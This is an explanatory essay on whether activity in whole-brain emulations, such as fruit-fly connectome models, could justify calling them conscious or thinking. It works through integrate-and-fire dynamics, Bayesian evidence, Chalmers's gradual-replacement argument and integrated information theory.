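# When a brain emulation's activity would justify calling it conscious or thinking

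## What a brain emulation is and what can be observed in it

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that copies the components and connections of one particular nervous system closely enough to run in its place. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes the basic method, which is to scan a brain in fine detail and then build software from the scan that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. This was pure theory at the time, but since 2024 several groups have run models of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly (*Drosophila melanogaster*), and some have connected such models to simulated bodies that walk. These models provide a small, concrete case for the old question of what activity in an emulation would justify calling it conscious or saying that it thinks.

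Here, a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, meaning that it has subjective experience of any kind, however dim. A system thinks if it guides what it does using an internal state that stands for something it is not currently sensing. In principle, a system could be conscious without thinking, or think without being conscious.

Researchers in this field distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outputs. An emulation reproduces them by running the same internal causal process, at some chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom give a formal version. Let a system have a state x that changes by a rule f in response to inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and let its outputs be O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if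 its own update rule is also f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. (Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no copy would track the original for long. The softer standard they suggest is an error smaller than the brain's own noise.)

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up. A true emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory trace or report that there was none.

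Whether an emulation captures enough of the brain depends heavily on the "chosen level of detail". Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions. Most of the experts they polled at a 2007 workshop guessed that a level between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside each cell would be enough. The fly models are at the coarse end of that range.

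### From a wiring map to a running model

A brain emulation starts from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and by how many synapses. To make one, researchers stain a brain with heavy metals, slice it very thin, photograph the slices under an electron microscope, and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes by hand. The connectome can be written as a large matrix A, where A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i and most entries are zero.

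Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned such a matrix into a running model of 127,400 neurons. They gave a neuron a negative sign (−1, inhibitory) if most of its output sites appeared to release GABA or glutamate, and a positive sign (+1, excitatory) otherwise. Then they multiplied each synapse count by the sending neuron's sign and by a constant, 0.275 millivolts per synapse. They tuned only this constant, so that activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons made the motor neuron of a particular feeding muscle fire at a sensible rate.

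Each neuron then follows the leaky integrate-and-fire equations:

dv/dt = (v₀ − v + g) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, v₀ is its resting value of −52 mV, and g is the input still acting on the neuron, in millivolts. The membrane time constant T is 20 ms and sets how slowly the voltage responds, while τ is 5 ms and sets how fast the input fades. When neuron j fires, it raises or lowers g in every neuron i that it connects to by the signed weight from j to i, after a delay of 1.8 ms. When v passes −45 mV, the neuron fires a spike, v returns to −52 mV, g returns to zero, and the neuron does not respond to input for 2.2 ms.

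Take a resting neuron that gets one spike from an excitatory neighbour with 200 synapses onto it. The spike sets g to 200 × 0.275 = 55 mV. In steps of one millisecond, v moves by a twentieth of (v₀ − v + g) at each step and g loses a fifth of its value:

| Time since the input arrived | g (mV) | v (mV) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 55.0 | −52.0 |
| 1 ms | 44.0 | −49.3 |
| 2 ms | 35.2 | −47.2 |
| 3 ms | 28.2 | −45.7 |
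| 4 ms | 22.5 | −44.6, so it fires and resets |

Real runs use finer steps, often 0.1 ms, which puts the spike at about 4.3 ms. If an inhibitory neighbour with 100 synapses fires at the same moment, g starts at 27.5 mV, and the voltage climbs to about −47.7 mV over roughly nine milliseconds, then falls back without a spike. The equations imply that a resting neuron needs at least about 162 synapses' worth of simultaneous input to fire.

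The whole model consists of this mechanism, repeated for every neuron at every step, and it leaves out a great deal. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that a synapse count does not give the strength or delay of a synapse, or the electrical properties of the neuron sending the signal. Shiu and colleagues also omit electrical junctions between neurons, hormones and other slow chemical signals, and spontaneous firing. Without input, their model brain is therefore completely silent, and inhibiting a silent neuron changes nothing downstream. Small modelling choices also affect the results. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) describes a version that drops every connection of fewer than five synapses, which probably explains why it responds too weakly to faint sugar.

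### What an observer can read off

A model's neural activity is far easier to record than an animal's. Every voltage and spike in a model is a number in memory that researchers can read directly. In living organisms, Zanichelli and colleagues report, nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons simultaneously at single-neuron resolution.

Spikes are the basic record of an emulation's activity. When Shiu and colleagues drove the model's sugar-sensing neurons on one side of the head at 10 spikes a second, 45 neurons responded, and at 200 a second 455 did, while the rest of the model brain stayed silent. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes a port of the model to specialised hardware, where activity also stayed within a few hundred neurons. Grouping the spikes by population and time reveals any rhythms. Researchers have used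 simulations of the fly's nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord, to identify a small circuit that generates the walking rhythm.

Intervening in an emulation is more informative than watching it. An experimenter can drive one neuron, or delete its output, and see what changes. Shiu and colleagues deleted the output of each of the 200 neurons most responsive to sugar to find those whose loss cut the feeding motor neuron's firing by a fifth or more. When they shuffled the connection weights, sugar input fired the motor neuron in one run out of 100, compared with every run with the real weights, so the response depends on the fly's own wiring.

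An emulation can also show activity that sustains itself, but this can be misleading. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran the same equations on 172,433 neurons covering a fly's brain and nerve cord. In this model, two groups of neurons in the first relay for smell excite each other. The network stayed silent when started from silence, but weak input from the smell receptors then switched the loop on, and 67% of the Kenyon cells (neurons in the fly's learning centre) kept firing after the input stopped. In a living fly, 5 to 10% of those cells respond to an odour. Minnick and colleagues attribute the excess to the model's lack of electrical junctions and to its treating one class of chemical synapse as full strength. When they scaled that class down to 0.15 of full strength, the network followed its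 input and went quiet when the input stopped.

Finally, the model can drive a body. Minnick and colleagues connected their network to a simulated fly, which walked around obstacles and reached 95% of the odour sources set out for it. A network with the same numbers of connections but shuffled partners reached only 18%, so the wiring contributes something. But two hand-written rules join the network to the body, and one of them computes the turn from the difference in odour between left and right. The network determines only whether the fly approaches or avoids, and how strongly, so anyone who watched only the walking would wrongly credit the emulated brain with the steering.

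### The 2008 ladder

Sandberg and Bostrom set out nine success criteria for emulation:

| Rung | Name | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components and how they interact |
| 1b | Complete scan | A full three-dimensional scan at high resolution |
| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list joined into one map |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A substantial range of the species' basic brain activity, such as slow-wave sleep or an awake state |
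| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of the species' behaviour and learning |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity closer to one particular brain than to any other |
| 6a | Social-role emulation | Able to fill a particular person's role, such as a job |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective states of the kind the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal-identity emulation | Correctly described as the same person continuing |

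Sandberg and Bostrom do not count the lowest three rungs as emulations. A database can be far from rung 3, since the model with the runaway loop in its smell relay used a real fly's wiring but its activity did not resemble a fly's. Rung 3 is also well short of rung 4. A model could produce convincing sleep waves with every synapse fixed, but Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation without synaptic change would be a badly confused mind, unable to form new long-term memories. A model on rung 4 could do everything a fly does without having the habits of any particular fly.

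The step to 6b is different in kind because further measurements of behaviour would not obviously settle whether an emulation has reached it. Sandberg and Bostrom say it is "not obvious" how far rungs 4 and 5 entail anything on rung 6, and they set rung 6 aside. They argue that everything up to 6a can be achieved without strong metaphysical assumptions, but that an emulation with subjective states requires at least multiple realizability, the assumption that different physical materials can carry the same mental state. In *From Structure to Self*, Koene (2025) makes the related engineering point that which tests would validate an emulation already depends on one's philosophy of mind.

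Sandberg and Bostrom argue, however, that if mental states depend wholly on physical ones, reaching rung 3 at a fine enough resolution would bring some or all of the higher rungs with it, and that a simulation of every particle in a brain would plausibly be fine enough. Theorists who hold that no ordinary computer can be conscious would reject even this. Researchers in the field hope that a much coarser simulation would do, because details below some scale stop mattering. Nobody has shown that a model with featureless neurons and one constant per synapse is detailed enough.

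### Activity, function and experience

In September 2026 a newly released fly connectome prompted many online videos in which fly brains appeared to play computer games. Mineault reports that some viewers were uneasy and that one suggested people were torturing the virtual fly. He holds that virtual fly brains are not conscious. The makers of the game-playing fly had trained it so heavily on one track that it made little use of what it saw.

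Concluding from such a video that the model is being tortured requires three claims, each of which needs separate evidence. The first is that the model's activity reproduces a pattern found in real brains. The second is that some state inside the model functions as memory or thought. The third is that the model has experiences, meaning that there is something it is like to be the model.

Activity without function is easy to find. The loop in the smell relay keeps firing after its trigger has gone, but it retains hardly any information about what triggered it. In that network, two quite different odours activated nearly the same Kenyon cells, with an overlap of 0.90 among the most active, and the learning centre's output was about the same whatever the odour. Sandberg and Bostrom mention that working memory in mammals may consist of self-sustaining activity, but a memory of an odour has to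 differ from one odour to the next.

Minnick and colleagues' learning experiment separates the two more sharply. They let certain synapses in the learning centre weaken whenever a punishment signal arrived. Before training, all 20 simulated flies went to the odour source. None did after training with odour and punishment together, but none did after punishment alone either, because most Kenyon cells were firing even without the odour and their synapses weakened anyway. In the version with the loop damped down, all 20 still approached the source after punishment alone, and none did after odour and punishment together. The avoidance after paired training looks much the same in both versions, but only in the damped one does the change in the synapses stand for a link between that odour and punishment. The damped version arguably counts as thinking by the thin definition given earlier, though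 this mostly shows how little that definition requires.

A modeller can also add a function, such as memory, by hand. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* lists components that come from neither the connectome nor the earlier model, two of which change how the simulated brain processes odour. A memory built that way may still be a memory, but it is weaker evidence that copying a fly's wiring copies the fly's ability to remember.

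None of this shows whether the network has experiences. The damped network's aversion is a fact about synaptic weights and turning, and theories of consciousness differ on whether any arrangement of such facts is sufficient for experience.

### How much a feature should move the probability

A feature is evidence of consciousness to the extent that it is more likely in a conscious emulation than in an unconscious one. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and under Bayes' rule we multiply the prior odds of consciousness by it to get the updated odds.

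Some invented figures show how this works. Say that somebody starts with a 5% probability that an emulation is conscious, which is odds of 1 to 19. She then finds a feature that 95% of conscious emulations would have and 90% of unconscious ones would have too. The ratio is 0.95/0.90, about 1.06, and her probability moves from 5% to about 5.3%. Suppose that the feature is instead one that 60% of conscious emulations would have and only 5% of unconscious ones. Now the ratio is 12, and her probability goes to about 39%. The common feature looks more like a hallmark of consciousness, since nearly every conscious emulation has it, and it is almost worthless as positive evidence. (Its absence would count for more, cutting the 5% to about 2.6%.)

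Researchers already apply this to real systems. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives each indicator of consciousness its own likelihood ratio and treats none as necessary or sufficient. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) estimates a combined ratio of roughly 28 for all its evidence about humans, which would raise a 5% prior to about 60%. The paper does not endorse the absolute probabilities its model produces, and only tentatively endorses comparisons between systems.

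For emulations, the difficult part of the ratio is the denominator, the chance that an unconscious emulation would show the feature anyway. Engineers build an emulation to reproduce what a brain does. If they succeed, it will have most of the brain's patterns whether or not it is conscious, and the ratio for each pattern will move towards one. Combining features helps less than it seems to. Ten independent weak features would together raise a 5% probability of consciousness only to about 8%, and features in a copied brain are rarely independent. The runaway loop in the smell relay produced both sustained and widespread firing, so a checklist would have counted the same loop twice.

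## The view that reproducing the brain's working is enough

Functionalists hold that mental states depend on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever those parts are made of. If they are right, an accurate emulation of a conscious brain would also be conscious, so an observer mostly need not worry about unconscious copies that show all the same features. The observer would still need to know whether functionalism is true and how accurate the emulation has to be.

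Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends a precise version of this view, the principle of organizational invariance. A system's functional organisation consists of its components, the states each component can be in, the rules by which each component's next state depends on the inputs and on the previous states of all the components, and the rules for the outputs. This is very nearly the update rule f from Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation, written separately for each component, and it leaves out what the components are made of. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share this organisation and are in corresponding states at the time. Chalmers's principle is that any functional isomorph of a conscious system, at a fine enough grain, has exactly the same kind of experiences.

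Chalmers means this as a law about the actual world. He grants that one can coherently imagine an isomorph that feels nothing, and opponents have proposed odd examples. Ned Block imagined the population of China organised to play the part of a brain's neurons, and John Searle imagined a brain built from water pipes. Chalmers replies that it seems just as odd for a hundred billion neurons to produce experience, yet they do. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) adds that only some properties survive simulation. A simulated rainstorm is not wet, but a simulated computer is a computer. Intuition alone won't settle which of these consciousness resembles, and he designed the gradual-replacement argument to resolve the question.

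### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Suppose the principle is false, and Robot, a silicon isomorph of some person, has no experience at all. We can then imagine a series of cases that leads from the person to Robot. In the first, a surgeon replaces one neuron with a chip that turns incoming chemical and electrical signals into digital ones, computes what the neuron would have done, and turns the result into chemical and electrical output. In the next, the surgeon also replaces a neighbouring neuron, and the two chips exchange digital signals directly. This continues until no neurons are left.

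Only the material changes along the series. Each chip responds to its inputs just as the neuron it replaced did, so the organisation and everything the person would do or say stay the same.

In the example, the person is at a basketball game, sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears a roaring crowd and has a throbbing headache. If Robot feels nothing, these experiences are vivid at the person's end of the series and absent at Robot's, so they must either vanish at a single step or fade over many.

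If consciousness vanished at a single step as chips replaced a brain's neurons one by one, swapping that neuron for its chip and back would make a whole field of experience disappear and return. Chalmers thinks this would require a discontinuity in the laws of nature unlike any we know of. One can also replace the critical neuron in ten smaller steps, ask at which of them consciousness vanishes, and keep dividing until someone's whole consciousness depends on a few molecules.

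The possibility that experience fades gradually is harder to dismiss. Chalmers describes Joe, who is halfway between the original person and Robot. Joe sees tepid pink where the original person saw bright red, hears a distant rumble, and has only a mild twinge in his head. Because he has the original's organisation, he still raves about the uniforms and complains about the noise. He is rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he experiences. When people's experience fades in ordinary life, as when they fall asleep, their functioning declines too. Chalmers concludes that Joe's experience most likely never faded, and hence that Robot is conscious.

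In Searle's earlier version, you notice yourself going blind and want to cry out, but you hear your own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the system could be the source of this horror, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did while the person was enjoying the game, and Searle surely wouldn't attribute the horror to the chips.

The fading argument does not rule out an isomorph that is conscious but sees blue where the person sees red. To argue against this possibility, Chalmers compares a series of cases between the two, each differing from the next by a tenth of the brain. Ten unnoticeable changes cannot add up to the difference between red and blue, so the experiences in some neighbouring pair must differ noticeably. He then imagines building the tenth of the brain that distinguishes that pair in silicon and installing it in the person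 beside the living circuit, with a switch between the two. Flipping the switch would change the person's experience of an apple from red to blue, but the person would notice nothing, because the rest of the brain would receive the same signals as before. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that experience could "dance" like this unnoticed.

He also suggests that somebody could in principle run this experiment, that the subject would report a steady red throughout, and that the result would be hard to dispute seriously. But his opponents predict the same report, so it would not favor either view. The argument rests entirely on how hard it is to believe in a change that the subject cannot notice.

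To get from a brain made of chips to a program, Chalmers imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people who follow rules. Each person then takes over the work of several neurons, keeping written records of every neuron's state, until one person does everything. A processor steps through a model fly brain in roughly the same way. Chalmers thinks that experience survives as long as the causal organisation does, even if that organisation exists only among marks on paper. Someone could accept the replacement by chips and still doubt this step, because the records now affect one another only through the person who keeps them.

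### The premise that critics deny

Chalmers's argument needs the premise that a conscious being who is rational and paying attention judges its own experience roughly correctly. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, rejects this premise for the switching case. He sees nothing absurd in introspection missing a real difference in experience if the signals reaching the front of the brain are identical. Anyone who doubts that Robot is conscious already thinks that a system can report vivid experience without having any, so they may fairly ask why they should trust Joe's reports.

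People can be this wrong about their own experience, as blind patients with Anton syndrome are when they insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that those patients have impaired reasoning, whereas Joe's cognitive processes work as well as the original person's. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports Block's answer that Joe's introspection is failing completely, and that calling it healthy because its organisation is unchanged assumes the point in dispute. That objection looks right, although Mogensen suspects that the argument could be repaired.

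Mogensen doesn't dispute the premise, but he denies that Joe's experience must either fade or vanish. Suppose that an experience just is a certain pattern of brain activity. As chips replace neurons, it becomes vague whether the thing in Joe's skull still counts as a brain. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, bit by bit. At some point it becomes indeterminate whether there is still a bronze statue of Aristotle, but there is never a bronze statue of someone else. Likewise, it becomes indeterminate whether Joe still has his original vivid experience, but he definitely never has a dimmer one, or any other, in its place. So the case doesn't involve anyone who is definitely conscious but mistaken about their experience.

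This response requires accepting borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers find unintelligible. It also requires holding that the neurons for hearing could not support conscious hearing by themselves. Otherwise a surgeon could replace only the visual neurons, and Joe would be blind without noticing, which brings back the original problem.

The argument makes functionalism a reasonable bet, at least for people. It applies poorly to flies, because Chalmers limits his premise to beings with enough conceptual sophistication to judge their own experiences, and a fly presumably makes no such judgements. If replacing half of a fly's brain dimmed its experience of odours, the fly would not be wrong about anything, so the outcome would not be absurd. To extend the view to flies, a functionalist has to take the human case as establishing a general law and then find separate grounds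 for thinking that living flies are conscious.

### How fine the copy must be

Chalmers's phrase "at a fine enough grain" means fine enough to determine the system's behavioural capacities and dispositions. He guesses that the level of neurons is sufficient, with other brain cells included if they turn out to matter. He explicitly assumes that a computer can reproduce what those components do.

Mandelbaum (2022) argues in *Everything and More* that a wiring map falls well short of reproducing the brain's working. It leaves out electrical connections between neurons, hormones, and neuromodulators, the chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons behave. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, every neuron and synapse is subject to neuromodulation. A modulator can make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts, or silence a whole circuit. Drugs can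 bring on sleep or hallucinations within minutes, probably without altering any connections.

A model that leaves out part of the brain's state can fail to meet the definition of an emulation. Suppose the state of a fly's brain consists of its voltages v, its synaptic inputs g and the level m of some hunger signal. If a hungry fly and a fed fly have the same v and g, their brains will still go on to do different things, because m differs. A model that tracks only v and g has one state for both flies, so it has to do the same thing for both. No one-to-one relabelling can match its states to the brain's, so it fails as an emulation at that grain, even if it reproduces the fed fly perfectly.

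How badly a model built from identical simple neurons fails therefore depends on which details matter:

| If experience depends on... | a model of identical integrate-and-fire neurons has... | so a functionalist should call it... |
|---|---|---|
| which neurons excite or inhibit which, and roughly how strongly | synapse counts with signs, and one constant for all of them | possibly a rough copy |
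| each cell's own ion channels and branching | the same constants for every cell | no copy |
| hormones and neuromodulators | no such variables | no copy |
| synapses that change with use | fixed weights, unless a modeller adds a learning rule | no copy of an animal that learns |

A system that does not copy a brain might still be conscious, because Chalmers gives a sufficient condition for consciousness, not a necessary one. Global workspace theorists, for example, hold that a state is conscious when it is available to many other processes at once, such as reasoning and speech. Mandelbaum counts this as a functionalist theory, and a crude network could conceivably meet its condition without copying any brain.

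A functionalist can respond to Mandelbaum by adding m to the model, since a chemical that changes how a neuron fires is as much a part of the causal organisation as a spike is. Mandelbaum accepts that this is the best reply and calls the result subneural functionalism, but he thinks it ruins the practical case for emulation. Emulation was appealing because one could copy the wiring without understanding the rest, and if the copy had to match the brain molecule for molecule, the project would be hopeless for a long time. However, a model with a few dozen chemical concentrations would be far richer than a connectome and still far simpler than a molecular duplicate, though nobody knows whether it would be enough.

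Mandelbaum also reports Block's argument that no functional role captures all of experience. People who briefly see three rows of four letters can afterwards report three or four letters from whichever row an experimenter cues, but only three or four in total without a cue. Block infers that they consciously saw all twelve. If he is right, consciousness can't be identified with availability for report. But a copy at the level of neurons would also include the activity behind the unreported letters, so the experiment counts against coarse versions of functionalism but not against Chalmers's principle.

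How finely an emulation copies the brain may matter for thinking as well as consciousness. Mandelbaum suspects that desires and motives involve feeling, and points out that doctors change people's moods and motivation by altering neuromodulators. An upload without motives might have no desires, and arguably no beliefs, since beliefs are partly defined by how they combine with desires to produce action. This is a demanding notion of thought. The thin definition requires only that a model use a stored state to stand for something absent, such as an odour, and a model without desires could still do that.

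### What a functionalist would accept as evidence

A toy network of three neurons, each either on or off, has eight possible states. If a recording shows it cycling through three of them, we learn what follows each of those three but not what follows the other five. Each of the five could lead to any of the eight, so 8⁵ = 32,768 different update rules would produce the same recording. A functionalist cares which of these rules the network has, and she can't determine that from one recording, however closely it resembles a recording of a brain.

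To find out, an experimenter has to push the network into states that it would not have visited by itself. For a fly that would mean presenting many odours, silencing neurons, injecting current and mimicking drugs, in the animal and in the model, and checking that the internal state moves the same way each time, to within the animal's own noise. The two versions of Minnick and colleagues' network, which only the punishment-alone test told apart, show how much a second test can add. (A replayed recording would match the original perfectly and fail at the first disturbance.)

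Nobody can test every state of a fly emulation's 127,400 neurons, so the evidence that it matches a fly's brain will always come from a sample. Inferring consciousness from a match also requires functionalism. Suppose somebody gives functionalism a 60% chance of being true at the level of detail tested, gives living flies a 30% chance of being conscious, and treats these as independent. If the emulation has a 90% chance of matching, the probability that it is conscious by this route is about 16%. Certainty of a match would raise that only to 18%.

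### Emulators trained only to predict

Mitelut (2024), in *A theory of neural emulators*, claims a good deal more than Chalmers. He proposes training a neural network on recordings of an animal's brain activity and behaviour until it predicts both, without mapping the brain's wiring or trying to copy its architecture. If the machine's behaviour matches the animal's, and it produces that behaviour by modelling the neural dynamics, he thinks it would probably share the animal's conscious states. The recordings could be coarse, and he sees no barrier in principle even to using brain scans. He calculates that recording from 15 rodents at 128 sites each, a thousand times a second for two years, would yield on the order of 100 trillion data points.

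Mitelut relies mainly on a conjecture that conscious states do not depend on the causal path that leads to them. Surgeons who stimulate the brains of awake patients can evoke emotions, images and an urge to act. He infers that conscious states depend on which neural states occur, and that an outside source can produce those neural states as well as the brain can.

The stimulation experiments don't show that an emulation would be conscious, because an electrode changes where a burst of activity starts and the patient's own neurons carry it on from there. A predictor trained on 128 averaged signals may have nothing that corresponds to those neurons, and if so, Chalmers's principle does not cover it. Mitelut considers an ideal emulator, trained on unlimited data at the finest scale, but he treats it as having its source's conscious states by definition, so it can't be evidence that an emulator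 would have them. He concedes that nobody knows at what level of emulation consciousness appears.

### Acting without knowing

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a "principle of analogy" for virtual animals, which is to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and to treat it accordingly. He told Gizmodo much the same, suggesting that we might want to err on the side of caution.

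This is a rule for acting under uncertainty, and following it isn't a reason to think that an emulation is conscious. Suppose that sparing a virtual fly some simulated punishment takes one unit of effort, and that the punishment would do 500 units of harm if the fly can suffer. The precaution is then worthwhile if the probability that the fly can suffer is above 0.2%. A researcher who puts that probability at 1% should take the precaution, even though she is 99% confident that the fly can't suffer.

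One objection is that the rule over-protects crude models. Protection depends on which animal the builders meant to copy, so a network of identical neurons that stays silent until someone stimulates it gets the same treatment as a perfect copy of a fly's brain. The rule could also do harm if it sent researchers back to experimenting on living animals, which are more likely to feel something. In the rule's defence, a bad copy might have a damaged mind rather than no mind. Sandberg told Live Science that early human emulations might be brain-damaged and that we would have a duty to look after them. Giving more protection to models that have matched their originals more closely when disturbed would meet most of the objection, but the necessary tests would be much harder to run than the models.

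Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, brought the question into the news in March 2026 when it connected a model fly brain to a simulated body. Its founder, Michael Andregg, called the result "a real uploaded animal". Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes him as writing, "We don't know what its experience is - nobody does", and reports that he said the company takes the possibility seriously. Functionalism gives little reason to call this fly conscious. By Eon's account, the model has simplified neurons and no learning, memory or hormonal changes, so it cannot shift between hunger and fullness as a real fly does. Kenneth Hayworth, who advises the company, had urged it not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

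Wright writes in *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?* that Eon believes a simulation reproducing every neuronal firing in a human brain would necessarily have that person's memories and feelings. This is Wright's paraphrase, and he quotes no founder on it. Taken literally, the claim goes beyond Chalmers, who also requires the firings to cause one another in the same way as in the brain. The neuroscientist Karl Friston told Wright that inferring experience from a simulation of a conscious system is "a category error", an objection that would apply however accurate the simulation was.

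## The views that no activity in an ordinary computer is enough

Friston's objection would apply to a perfect emulation as much as to a crude one, and two theories of consciousness offer reasons for it. Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first published in 2004, identifies consciousness with a physical system's own cause-and-effect structure, and its proponents think the circuits in an ordinary computer affect one another in the wrong way. Biological naturalism holds that consciousness depends on properties of living things that a computer program lacks. Both theories imply that an emulation on an ordinary computer would experience little or nothing, whatever its simulated neurons did. They could disagree, however, about a brain built from chips whose circuits affected one another differently.

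### How to calculate Φ

Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, start from features they think every experience has and work back to what a physical system would need to have experiences. Two of these features matter most here. Each experience is specific, meaning that it differs from every other experience one could have had. It is also unified. Someone who sees the word HONEYMOON on a blank page does not have separate experiences of HONEY and MOON. Tononi and Koch infer that a conscious system must constrain its own past and future in a specific way, and do so as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. Φ (phi) measures how far a system meets this condition.

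A simplified version of the calculation needs only two units, A and B, each either on or off. At every tick, each unit copies the other. A is now on and B is off.

This state implies that A was off and B was on one tick ago, and that the same will be true one tick from now. In each direction that leaves one possibility out of four, which is two bits of information. Cutting the signal from A to B means replacing it with random noise. A will still turn off, but B could be on or off, so two of the four next states remain possible and the current state supplies only one bit. The cut has therefore destroyed one bit. The final value is the smallest loss across all the ways of cutting the system. Cutting the signal from B to A also destroys one bit, so the final value is one bit.

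Compare a second pair, in which each unit ignores the other and reverses itself at every tick:

| | Each unit copies the other | Each unit reverses itself |
|---|---|---|
| Starting with A on and B off | the two swap states at every tick | the two swap states at every tick |
| Starting with both on | both stay on | both turn off, then on again |
| Information lost at the least damaging cut | 1 bit | 0 bits |

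If the pairs begin from the first starting point, no one could use a recording to distinguish them. But the units of the second pair send each other no signals, so noise on the line between them changes nothing and the pair has zero Φ. A one-way chain, in which A drives B, also has zero Φ, because B sends nothing back to A and a cut in that direction changes nothing. Purely feed-forward networks therefore have zero Φ, however impressive their output. Critics base an objection on this, called the unfolding argument.

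In the current version of the theory, which Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues published in 2023, the full calculation weights information by probability and measures it in ibits. Φ is a sum over all the combinations of units that make a difference of their own and over the relations between them. IIT also has a rule for where a conscious system begins and ends. Where candidate sets of units overlap, only the most integrated set counts, and IIT's proponents call it a complex. Two people in conversation affect each other, but each brain is far more integrated than the pair, so IIT implies that there are two experiences and no third one belonging to the conversation.

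Activity matters little in integrated information theory. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows three-unit systems that are in the same state, with one unit on and two off, but have different values of Φ because their connections differ. Tononi and Koch predict that a nearly silent cortex could support experience. A neuron that is silent but could have fired still constrains what the system may do next. If a drug had disabled that neuron, a recording of the activity would look the same, but the neuron would contribute nothing.

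### Why the chip counts and the simulated neurons don't

A functionalist could accept much of this, because she also cares about what a system would do from states it never visits. She could tell the two pairs of units apart by starting each pair with both units on. She disagrees with IIT about what to apply the calculation to.

In the fly models, a spike in neuron j raises the input g in neuron i. Physically, a processor fetches a weight and a value of g from memory, adds them, and writes the sum back. Tononi and Koch regard the interaction between the neurons as virtual and think only the processor's operations involve real causes. They compare the simulated neurons to a simulated star, which does not bend space-time around the computer running it. The computer has its own mass and may also have some Φ of its own, so they would analyse its transistors.

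They suspect that the computer would break up into many tiny complexes, each with very little Φ and operating at the speed of the computer's clock, because each transistor takes input from only a few others and passes output to only a few. The software would make no difference to this, according to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021). In the runaway loop in the fly's smell relay, for example, two groups of neurons excite each other. An ordinary computer uses the same circuitry to update both groups in turn, and their mutual excitation exists only as numbers that it reads and rewrites. What the processor writes still affects what it later reads, and because of this physical feedback, the machine's Φ need not be zero under IIT.

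IIT allows units larger than transistors. Tononi and Koch think the relevant units in a human brain are probably neurons over about a tenth of a second, not molecules over a nanosecond. One might therefore call the choice of transistors arbitrary and treat the blocks of memory holding each neuron's state as the units. But under the theory, the right scale is the one at which integration is greatest, so calling a block "neuron j" isn't enough to make it a unit. Somebody would have to show that the blocks constrain one another more as wholes than the transistors do.

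Under IIT, a machine with different wiring could have more experience than an ordinary computer while producing exactly the same spikes. Suppose engineers built a fly brain with one physical component for each neuron and a physical connection for each synapse, and its spikes exactly matched those in a laptop's simulation. A functionalist would have no reason to treat the two differently, provided both had the right organisation. Under IIT, the laptop would have almost no experience, but the purpose-built machine might have about as much as a fly. Tononi and Koch say that such hardware might one day approximate our own level of consciousness. *The Problem with Phi* (Cerullo, 2015) rejects the theory but describes the same contrast between brain-like devices and ordinary computers.

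Calling a chip "neuromorphic" is not enough to determine how these views apply to it. Loihi 2, the specialised chip on which one group ran the fly model, is digital, and each of its cores handles many neurons. It therefore falls somewhere between the two machines and would need its own analysis.

### Four units and the computer that simulates them

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, including Tononi and Koch, designed a basic stored-program computer to simulate a network called PQRS. PQRS has four binary units with feedback among them and fixed rules for what each does next. The computer is made of 117 units of the same simple kind. Given the same starting state, it always produces the same stream of outputs as PQRS.

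*From cacophony to hierarchy* reports that PQRS has a Φ of 391.25 ibits and that the computer simulating it has less than 6. The computer has about 29 times as many parts as PQRS but less than a sixty-fifth of its Φ. Findlay and colleagues also argue that the conclusion holds whichever system the computer simulates. They extend it to brains with some caution, writing that a computer could reproduce our behaviour, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain", without reproducing our experience.

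This may not be a counterexample to Chalmers, whose principle doesn't cover systems that merely share their outputs. Findlay and colleagues describe the two systems as fully functionally equivalent, but *From cacophony to hierarchy* classes them as equivalent only in behaviour, because they reach the same outputs by different algorithms. A functionalist could therefore agree that the 117-unit computer lacks whatever experience PQRS has. Chalmers and IIT's proponents would still disagree about a program that kept a separate record for each of the four units and updated them by the right rules. Chalmers would say that this program preserves the organisation, while IIT's proponents would still want to look at the computer's circuits.

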